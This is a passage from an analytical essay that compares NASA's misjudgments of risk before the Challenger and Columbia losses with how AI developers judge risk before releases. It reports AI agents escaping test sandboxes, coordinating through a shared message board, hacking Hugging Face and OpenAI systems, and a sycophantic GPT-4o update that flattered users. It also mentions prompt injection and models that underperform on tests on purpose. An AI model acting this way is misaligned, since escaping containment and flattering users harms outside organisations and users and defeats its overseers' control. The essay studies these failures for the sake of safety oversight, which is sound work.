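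The experiments show that taking one side can change a sincere judgment within a single session, at least when the evidence is ambiguous. Thiokol's managers were in a comparable position the night before Challenger's launch, with an important customer and inconclusive data. When Jerald Mason asked Robert Lund to put on his management hat, he assumed that a person can change roles and still see the facts clearly. The agents in the experiments could not do so even when paid to. But Lund also faced a reversed burden of proof, which changed the standard for launching. Pressure probably affected both his judgment and his standard that night, and neither the experiments nor the testimony can show how much it affected each.

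### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA redesigned the booster joint. It also made reforms related to how it judged risk. It created a safety office at headquarters, reviewed its critical items, and submitted that review to outside auditors, who called for numerical estimates of risk.

The Rogers Commission wanted a safety office that had direct authority throughout the agency and was independent of the programs it oversaw. James Fletcher, NASA's administrator, set up the office in July 1986, and it soon began studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime and the shortage of spare parts. But its head did not get direct authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which NASA's leadership created after the second accident. Safety staff at the field centers still got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting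 Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization".

NASA began reviewing critical items in March 1986. Engineers had to re-examine how each critical part could fail, resubmit every Criticality 1 and 1R item for a new waiver, and redesign any item that did not pass. The outside audit of this work took 14 months. Its report, the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), was favorable overall, but the auditors found that NASA put little effort into creative ways to remove the possible failures.

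The vague labels that the auditors criticized also leave room for biased judgment. "Very unlikely" seemed to mean about 1 in a million when it described a part failing, but about 1 in 100 when it described the chance that the failure of a part with no backup would destroy the shuttle. A reviewer who wants to keep flying can easily obscure a risk with a phrase that covers a 10,000-fold range. The National Research Council wanted analysts to give each probability a number, a range of uncertainty and a written reason, and to analyze facts that pointed to a higher risk.

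NASA began to calculate the risk of whole flights, but it did not routinely use such analysis when deciding whether to accept a particular danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it.

### How falling foam became routine

Columbia's last flight tested these reforms. The shuttle's design rules did not allow the External Tank to shed debris. The tank needed foam insulation to keep its propellants cold, and the orbiter's heat shield was so delicate that pressing a thumbnail into parts of it left a mark. Yet debris hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle for launch if they had known this would happen.

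The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence that foam had come off the shuttle's external tank on 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had pictures. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand over a fitting that joined the orbiter to the tank.

| Launch | Foam lost from or around the left bipod ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
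| June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Logged an anomaly, repaired the orbiter's tiles and closed the case |
| January 1990 | Part of a divot up to 28 inches across | Made small holes in nearby foam to let out trapped gas |
| June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk, and another said there was no safety issue |
| October 1992 | A corner 8 by 4 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
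| March 1994 | A piece 1 by 3 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | A corner 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Asked for a study of the cause and kept flying |
| January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | Concluded during the flight that the crew was safe |

NASA's rules required it to resolve an in-flight anomaly, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. In 1983, managers counted the foam anomaly as resolved once technicians had repaired the tiles, although nobody had stopped the foam from falling off. Following that precedent, NASA treated foam damage as a maintenance job that took up time between flights. It eventually classed the damage as "in-family", meaning within past experience, much as the reviewers in Vaughan's cycle had compared new O-ring damage with old.

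That experience was also incomplete. Before Columbia's last launch, NASA knew of only four of the six earlier flights that had lost foam from the ramp. Including Columbia's last flight, foam came off the ramp on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, or about one in ten.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about the foam like those that Ray, Boisjoly and others had written about the O-rings. Before Columbia's launch, engineers and managers seem to have largely agreed that foam was not a threat. That makes concealment by managers an even less likely explanation than it was for Challenger.

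### The Node 2 deadline and the missing pictures

NASA management had set February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. Repairs to other shuttle parts had used up all the slack in the schedule, and employees were working evenings and weekends to meet the date. When the bipod ramp lost foam in October 2002, the group that examined launch photographs recommended logging an anomaly. Shuttle program managers refused, although NASA had logged one after every earlier bipod loss it knew about. They asked for an explanation by 5 December, more than three weeks after the next scheduled launch, and then let that deadline slip until after Columbia's flight as well.

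The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the Node 2 deadline had encouraged managers to keep flying. It also thought they had become used to foam loss over the years. NASA had already accepted foam loss in 1983 and 1992, so the deadline cannot explain why it first did so. The deadline may explain why managers treated the October 2002 loss more leniently than earlier ones, though this is an inference from the timing.

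Foam struck Columbia's wing about 82 seconds after lift-off on 16 January 2003. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, and those at Kennedy asked the Department of Defense for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Program managers canceled the request and apologized to the Department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". They asked the engineers assessing the damage to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, without telling them how. As on the eve of Challenger's launch, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but this time they needed the pictures to do so.

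Linda Ham, who led the Mission Management Team, repeatedly described foam as a maintenance problem. She was also due to manage launch integration for the next mission, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. Her position was similar to that of the agents in the conflict-of-interest experiments.

The canceled request for images of Columbia's wing is better evidence of what managers believed than the Challenger teleconference. Columbia was already in orbit, so refusing to look at the wing could not help that flight launch on time. Managers who privately feared for the crew would have wanted the pictures, unless they thought that nothing could be done. Some managers did tell investigators that NASA could not have helped the crew, but the board worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved them. After the accident, the shuttle's program manager still doubted that foam was the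 cause and said that managers were "comfortable" with their earlier assessments. Both he and Milton Silveira, who defended the 1 in 100,000 figure in 1986, seem to have believed what they had been saying.

### A safety office that depended on the program

The headquarters safety office signed the certificate for each launch, so it could have formally objected to the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found several reasons why it did not. The program manager had a safety staff of one. Safety offices at the field centers in effect sold their services to the programs, so a program's budget determined how much safety work it got. One official at Johnson held safety positions for the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at the same time. He ran the safety review before each launch, so he had to assess his own work independently.

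In 1999 an independent team warned NASA that the program was using past success to justify greater risk and that its safety organization was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

Even with a veto, safety staff would probably have approved the flight, because they had few analysts of their own and relied on the program's account of the foam problem. A veto would have been useful if they had thought the foam was dangerous but lacked the power to act. The board made a similar point when it wrote that cost and schedule pressures could "easily and unintentionally influence safety deliberations". To guard against sincere errors, a safety office needs the money and staff to make its own estimate as well as the authority to act on it.

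### One agency, two accidents and 87 safe flights

NASA's administrators, Congress and the White House had all changed between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but the pattern was much the same. Damage violated the design, a series of reviews accepted it, and engineers had to prove there was a danger. This counts against any explanation that depends on the character of a few managers at Marshall or Thiokol in 1986, and in favor of structural explanations such as Vaughan's.

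The Columbia board's report is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it first appears. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, so its agreement with her theory is not an independent test. Investigators looking for similarities after a second accident are also likely to find some.

Comparing two accidents in one agency also cannot separate the effects of culture from those of money, because NASA's budget and habits changed together. In the 1990s it cut safety staff, handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor and dropped tens of thousands of government inspections. The flight-software group kept strict standards within the same agency, which suggests that habits and organization matter apart from money, but it is only one group. A better comparison would need programs with similar budgets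 and different cultures, or the reverse.

Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA flew 87 missions in a row without losing a shuttle. NASA (2013) says its human spaceflight program renewed its focus on safety for a number of years after Challenger. If the risk per flight had stayed at 1 in 10, the retrospective estimate for Challenger's last flight, the chance of 87 safe flights would have been about 1 in 10,000. Either the shuttle became much safer after 1986 or that estimate was too high.

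The two losses alone cannot show whether the program became safer after Challenger. If the risk had been the same on every flight up to Columbia's last, the earlier loss would have been equally likely to fall on any of the 112 flights before it. It would have had about a 22 percent chance of falling within the first 25, so a program that had not improved could easily have produced the same record. Even if safety did improve, the redesigned joint may have contributed more than the new safety office. At least five of the 87 flights between the two losses shed foam from the bipod ramp, and NASA mostly treated their safe return as evidence that the foam was harmless.

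## Why AI developers might, or might not, misjudge which failures are credible

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing one, it has to judge which failures are credible enough to guard against and how much risk to accept, as NASA did before a launch. It also competes for customers and investors, so a finding that delays a release costs it money. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangers to test for and what to do when they find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

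### The argument from earlier disasters

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that frontier developers are prone to drift toward failure even if their staff are careful and well-meaning. They take four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like friction, until the people who argue for caution have to prove their case.
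- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy, as in Vaughan's account, keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Erosion of independent oversight turns regulators into partners of the companies they regulate.

The cases are Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the control room showed confusing, partly contradictory readings. Operators had long handled small faults informally instead of reporting them, and their training did not cover this combination of faults.

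To compete with a new Airbus plane, Boeing modified the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which was faster and cheaper and spared airlines expensive simulator training. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when it rose too steeply. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and it assessed each change as acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency responsible for regulating Boeing. Of the three cases, Boeing's situation is the closest to an AI company's, because Boeing was a business trying to keep up with a rival.

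Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are in a worse position than these organizations because all four mechanisms operate in AI companies at once, while each past case showed mainly one. But all four were present in the Challenger case. NASA had a schedule it could not meet, a run of safe flights, briefings that left out warnings as they moved up the hierarchy, and safety staff who depended on the people they were checking.

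Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They chose organizations that investigators had examined exhaustively, which usually happens after a disaster. Suppose the four mechanisms appear in every organization that has a disaster and in nine in ten of those that never have one. Finding them in an AI company would then raise the odds of a disaster by only about 11 percent. If they appeared in just one in ten of the disaster-free organizations, finding them would raise the odds tenfold.

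Barkett and colleagues do not give such a count, but they cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to health care. They take this as evidence that the problem is general. However, if nearly every organization drifts and few have disasters, drift is a poor predictor of disaster.

It is also unclear what standard AI companies would be drifting from. NASA had the original design of the joint, but AI has no mature engineering standard, so whatever the industry does tends to become the baseline. The nearest substitute is a company's own earlier safety framework.

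### Five ways for bias to enter

A company can leave a scenario off its list of dangers, as the analysts for the Galileo launch did with any accident less likely than 1 in 10 million. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people's beliefs, out of the framework and left it to other policies. An outside researcher told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

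The word "measurable" is the most questionable, because a danger can be real before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI partly allows for this with a second list of dangers to research, including models that deliberately underperform on tests. No company can test for everything, so a shorter list doesn't by itself show bias. But a company has less reason to collect evidence about a danger it has dropped, and without evidence it is unlikely to put the danger back on the list.

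A company might also rewrite a threshold as its models approach it. In April and again in July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since the July revision, a model that makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define.

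That may be a fair correction. But NASA and Thiokol also had a rationale each time they relaxed the standard for the joint. People who already know roughly how a model performs cannot easily tell whether they would have chosen the same wording without that knowledge. Rewriting a framework can also make it stricter. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began revising its own framework as models approached or reached the top thresholds, and it was adding stronger monitoring at the same time.

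Once a model is in use, people may read the lack of a disaster as proof that it is safe. Johann Rehberger, in an essay quoted by Willison in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, describes this happening with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Companies let models act on text that could contain such instructions, usually nothing goes wrong, and they gradually drop human checks. The lack of a disaster is even weaker evidence of safety for software under attack than it was for O-rings, because attackers, unlike hot gas, look for weak points.

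People outside the companies find safe releases reassuring too. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by acting against its makers' intentions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence about harms that would show up quickly in ordinary use, but weak evidence about harms that the model would cause only in rare situations.

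When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it did on the eve of Challenger's launch. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not enough to show that the risk is high. In this zone, a company would hold back if it had to demonstrate safety, but go ahead if its critics had to demonstrate danger.

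Anthropic says it took the cautious course and added safeguards. But it had promised that once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund report that it dropped this promise in February 2026. It now recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument, at a higher threshold, but doesn't commit to making one itself.

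Finally, the people who judge a model's risk may have a stake in its release. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well Opus 4.6 could work on its own had become too easy to be informative. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to decide whether the model could easily replace an entry-level researcher, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. People who work with a model every day may know its weaknesses best, but Rocketdyne's engineers, who knew the shuttle's main engine best, were far more optimistic about it than Marshall's engineers.

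McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, argues that reports become less reliable when the person who reads them also judges the writer's performance. The writer learns that unwelcome findings bring doubt and extra scrutiny, and starts to shade reports toward what the reader already believes. The reader then hears agreement from everyone and becomes more confident. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision at that company. McEntire's argument concerns what people report, but the experiments with auditors and agents suggest that people's private opinions can shift as well. Anthropic seems to recognize the danger, since it bars outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, a standard its own employees could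 not meet.

### Accepting more risk with an honest estimate

A company can also take too much risk while estimating it perfectly. Suppose a release earns the company B and has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs the world L. The company bears only a fraction f of that loss, through lawsuits, lost customers or its own collapse. If it considers only its own profit, it will release the model when its expected loss is smaller than its gain:

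p × f × L < B

If a company gains B from taking a risk and bears a fraction f of the possible loss L, it will accept any probability of failure up to B/(fL). If it bore the whole loss, the limit would be B/L. When f is 1 percent, the limit is a hundred times higher, even though the company has judged the risk correctly.

The table uses an invented gain of $10 billion and an invented loss of $100 trillion. Its last column shows what happens if the company also underestimates the risk by a factor of ten.

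| Share of the loss the company bears | Highest risk accepted, honest estimate | Highest risk accepted, estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

The effects of underestimating a risk and bearing only part of the loss multiply, and an outsider who sees only the release cannot separate them. A company that accepts a risk of 1 in 100 might estimate the risk accurately but bear only 1 percent of the loss, or it might bear the whole loss but underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

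For the worst disasters, f must be small. A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, which is 1 percent of the loss in this example. If the disaster were ten times worse, the company would still lose only its own value, so it would still accept a 1 in 100 risk even though B/L would have fallen to 1 in 100,000.

The formula exaggerates the problem in one respect, because B includes only the company's profit, and users and patients may benefit from a model too. If the total benefit to everyone is ten times the company's profit, the right limit in the example is 1 in 1,000, and the company accepts ten times the right level of risk instead of a hundred times.

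Competition can again raise the level of risk a company will tolerate. A company may reason that a rival will release a similar model anyway, so its own release adds little danger. If ten companies each accepted an extra risk of 1 in 1,000, they could together create a risk of about 1 in 100. When Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, one executive said it made little sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This argument for tolerating more risk would apply even if everyone agreed on how large the risk was.

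Tolerance and estimates can also affect each other. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop development. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A strict rule limits how much risk a company may knowingly accept, but it also gives the company more reason to estimate that the risk is small, so it works best if someone else makes the estimate.

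### Why the comparison with NASA may fail

NASA's managers encouraged people to think of the shuttle as nearly as safe as an airliner, whereas AI executives warn publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues concede that several AI companies are among the most prominent in warning of these dangers, that they employ large safety teams, and that the field is much more aware of organizational failure than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. AI companies' staff can also read Vaughan's book, which did not exist in 1985.

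Some of the companies have also reached conclusions unfavorable to themselves. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. Less than a month later, it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI also slowed its training of new models and accepted "great cost and delays" to make its research systems more secure, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic rated the overall risk in one of its own assessments as "very low, but higher than for previous models". NASA's managers, by contrast, never raised their failure estimate for the boosters as the evidence of damage grew.

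Critics of the industry suspect that commercial incentives instead lead AI companies to overstate danger. If a company says its product could threaten civilization, investors and customers may conclude that the product is extremely powerful. Frightened governments might also impose rules that large companies can afford and small rivals cannot. Barkett and colleagues note that for some companies, talking about safety is "part of the commercial identity". If these critics are right, the comparison with NASA gets the direction of the bias wrong.

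Fear of the consequences is another reason for caution. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the largest companies "hostages of one another", because recklessness by one can push the others to follow. He argues that they need to regulate themselves before they suffer serious legal and reputational harm. They also face some outside rules, and OpenAI (2026) has a separate framework explaining how it meets safety requirements in California and the European Union. No profit could make up for a disaster that killed most people, since it would probably kill the executives and their families too.

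These are good reasons to doubt that AI companies are simply repeating NASA's mistake, but they do not all concern the same judgment. Warning about future AI costs a company little today and may even help it sell its products, while finding that its current model is too dangerous to release costs it revenue immediately. A company could therefore exaggerate the danger of AI in general while underestimating the danger of its own current model. OpenAI's announcements about Astra are better evidence against bias than speeches about the future, because they concerned a particular product and added to its costs.

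Fear of lawsuits and lost customers works best at deterring harms that a company could survive and pay for. Executives also have a personal stake in avoiding a catastrophe, which gives them a strong reason to be careful if they believe the danger is real. But that stake does not correct a sincere mistake about the danger, such as the one made by Challenger's managers, who did not want to lose a crew either.

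Changes to safety frameworks are harder to interpret. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that these changes, and the resignations of safety researchers, are consistent with both drift and organizations learning under difficult conditions. Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework but later viewed it more positively, partly because they thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place promises it would not honor.

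Barkett and colleagues suggest one way to tell drift from learning. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen its thresholds. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time.

A series of revisions might show whether a company is biased toward looser rules, though a single revision can't. If looser and stricter revisions were equally likely, five looser ones in a row would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. Even that wouldn't prove bias, because the company's early rules might have been too strict, since they were guesses about models that did not yet exist.

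### No count of failed rockets

The most important difference between the two cases is that Ullian could count failed rockets, so anyone could compare management's estimate with a record that NASA had not created. People could argue that the shuttle was more reliable than older rockets, but not plausibly several thousand times more reliable. There is no comparable record for AI, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale these frameworks are meant to prevent.

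A run of safe releases is, by itself, weak evidence of safety. If companies had released 50 similar models without a catastrophe, the method used for the shuttle's 24 safe flights would rule out only risks above about 1 in 17 per release. In fact, the models are not similar, because each generation can do things the previous one could not. Testing individual models does not make up for this, because Anthropic itself says that the science of evaluation is not good enough to give definite answers.

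Barkett and colleagues also point out that near misses are harder to interpret in AI. Engineers could measure the erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning or just how the system normally works. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger worse, since nobody can correct a fault they cannot see, but it also makes their argument harder to test.

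The companies seldom state their conclusions precisely enough for anyone to measure any error in them. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low", but a phrase like that can cover very different probabilities, as the National Research Council found with NASA's labels.

Feynman exposed the disagreement at Marshall by asking four people to write down their estimates of the chance of failure. An AI company could privately ask its executives, safety researchers and outside reviewers for similar estimates before each release. A large gap between people who depend on the release and people who do not would suggest bias on one side or the other. But without a count of past failures like Ullian's, the gap would not show which group was closer to the truth.

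## What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have explained several of their decisions in enough detail to show what evidence they had and how they weighed it. The companies themselves gave most of these accounts after something had gone wrong, so the accounts have the same weakness as testimony after an accident.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

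OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who had spent time with the model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favorable measurements over an unease that nobody could quantify, and later called this "the wrong call".

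OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But the release process did not test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with deliberate misuse.

The user trial was weak evidence because people like flattery. Suppose 80 percent of good updates and 90 percent of flattering ones do well in such a trial. A good result would then raise the odds that an update is flattering by a factor of 1.125. The training had a similar flaw because one change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

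OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from around that time that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews, but does not connect them to this launch. Commercial interest may instead have affected the launch through the choice of measurement, because users' approval also brings them back to the product.

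Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern on the eve of Challenger's launch, and under OpenAI's new rule a tester in his position would not have to.

### When a rival lowers its standards

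Nine days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had published a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

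The clause drew criticism, as Fortune reported. It does not change anyone's estimate of a danger, but it allows a competitor's behavior to change how much danger OpenAI will accept. The condition about overall risk is the hardest to apply. Suppose a rival's model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, and OpenAI's model, under the looser rules, has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of at least one disaster is:

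1 − (0.99 × 0.999) = 1.099 percent

The total has risen only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent, but OpenAI's model has added almost exactly as much risk as it would have if the rival did not exist. The rival's release makes OpenAI's less harmful only if both models would enable the same disasters, for example because a criminal whom one model refuses could use the other. OpenAI itself would have to judge whether this is the case, just after a competitor had gained an advantage. The promise of a public acknowledgment at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

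### Anthropic's revised policy

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had pledged in the first version of its policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced that pledge with a list of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests were ambiguous, and even a long laboratory trial on biological risk had not resolved the ambiguity. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, the company had hoped its thresholds would help persuade governments to act, but governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers protection against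 the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

None of these reasons implies that the danger is smaller than Anthropic had thought. The company still regarded the failures as credible but would no longer promise to stop on its own because of them. This revision looks more like drift than learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, because two of the three reasons concern politics and feasibility, and the revision weakened a firm commitment.

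Anthropic did reject the less honest option of defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply. NASA had taken a similar option when it reinterpreted its certification rule to allow cracked turbine blades. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The original promise was therefore weaker than many readers believed, though Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the wrong impression.

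Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with published safety goals that are not binding, and it will grade its own progress toward them. It also promised a report on the risks from its models every three to six months.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to be cut off from the open internet. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, escaped the sandboxes and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

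The agents had given several warnings before the attack. The dates below come mainly from a technical report by OpenAI, and the contact on 17 July is from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent, stuck on an impossible task, tried to reach the internet and failed | No known response |
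| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet | An internal team noticed at about this time, but the tests continued |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the shared service | On-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed the service | Responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and began blocking the known routes |
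| 7 July | None | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents found new routes out and broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 17 July | Agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, discovered that its agents were responsible and said so publicly |

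OpenAI had recognized that an agent might try to reach the internet, since the sandbox controls existed partly to prevent unauthorized traffic. It was less prepared for agents in separate tests to share their discoveries and exploit unknown flaws in the service that connected them.

OpenAI also protected its tests less well than its products. It switched off some safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. It had software for monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, but did not use it on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The company seems to have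 thought of release as the dangerous step and testing as preparation for it.

On 27 June, staff advised that the test could continue, even though they knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have seen hacking as normal during a hacking test, much as O-ring erosion came to seem normal for the boosters.

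Stopping the test would probably have done little harm compared with a break-in. If a break-in were 1,000 times as harmful as a pause, staff should have paused whenever they thought the probability of a break-in was above 1 in 1,000, even if they considered one unlikely.

Information also did not reach the people who needed it. One team had seen agents using the message board in May, and on-call responders identified it in June. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. They fixed the flaws they had found. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

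The 8 May attempt had also involved an impossible task, and such tasks turned out to be a major cause of the attack. The main hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

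The main model was not intended for release, so a rush to release a product is a poor explanation for the decision to continue. Pressure to keep research moving may have contributed, but OpenAI's account contains no direct evidence of it.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

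### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Office of the Attorney General, 2026) says the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

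California's suit accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs that its agents had escaped, and Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The suit also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal of its conduct.

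Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards. The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, but it does not answer the claim that the attack was foreseeable. If every major lab had recognized the problem before July, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

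The company concedes part of the state's case in its documents. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published the same day uses "should have". A company can accept that it should have acted on a warning and still deny that it could have predicted what would follow.

The answer depends on what people should have foreseen. By the end of May, another escape to the internet was clearly foreseeable, because a team had already noticed one. An attack on an outside company was harder to predict. OpenAI's investigation found that in May its agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, once to create a repository on the site. That was a strong precedent, but it is not clear that anyone at OpenAI knew about it before July. As with the O-ring temperatures, the evidence was in the records, but someone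 still had to find it and put it together.

### Anthropic's two readings of its own incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left internet access on.

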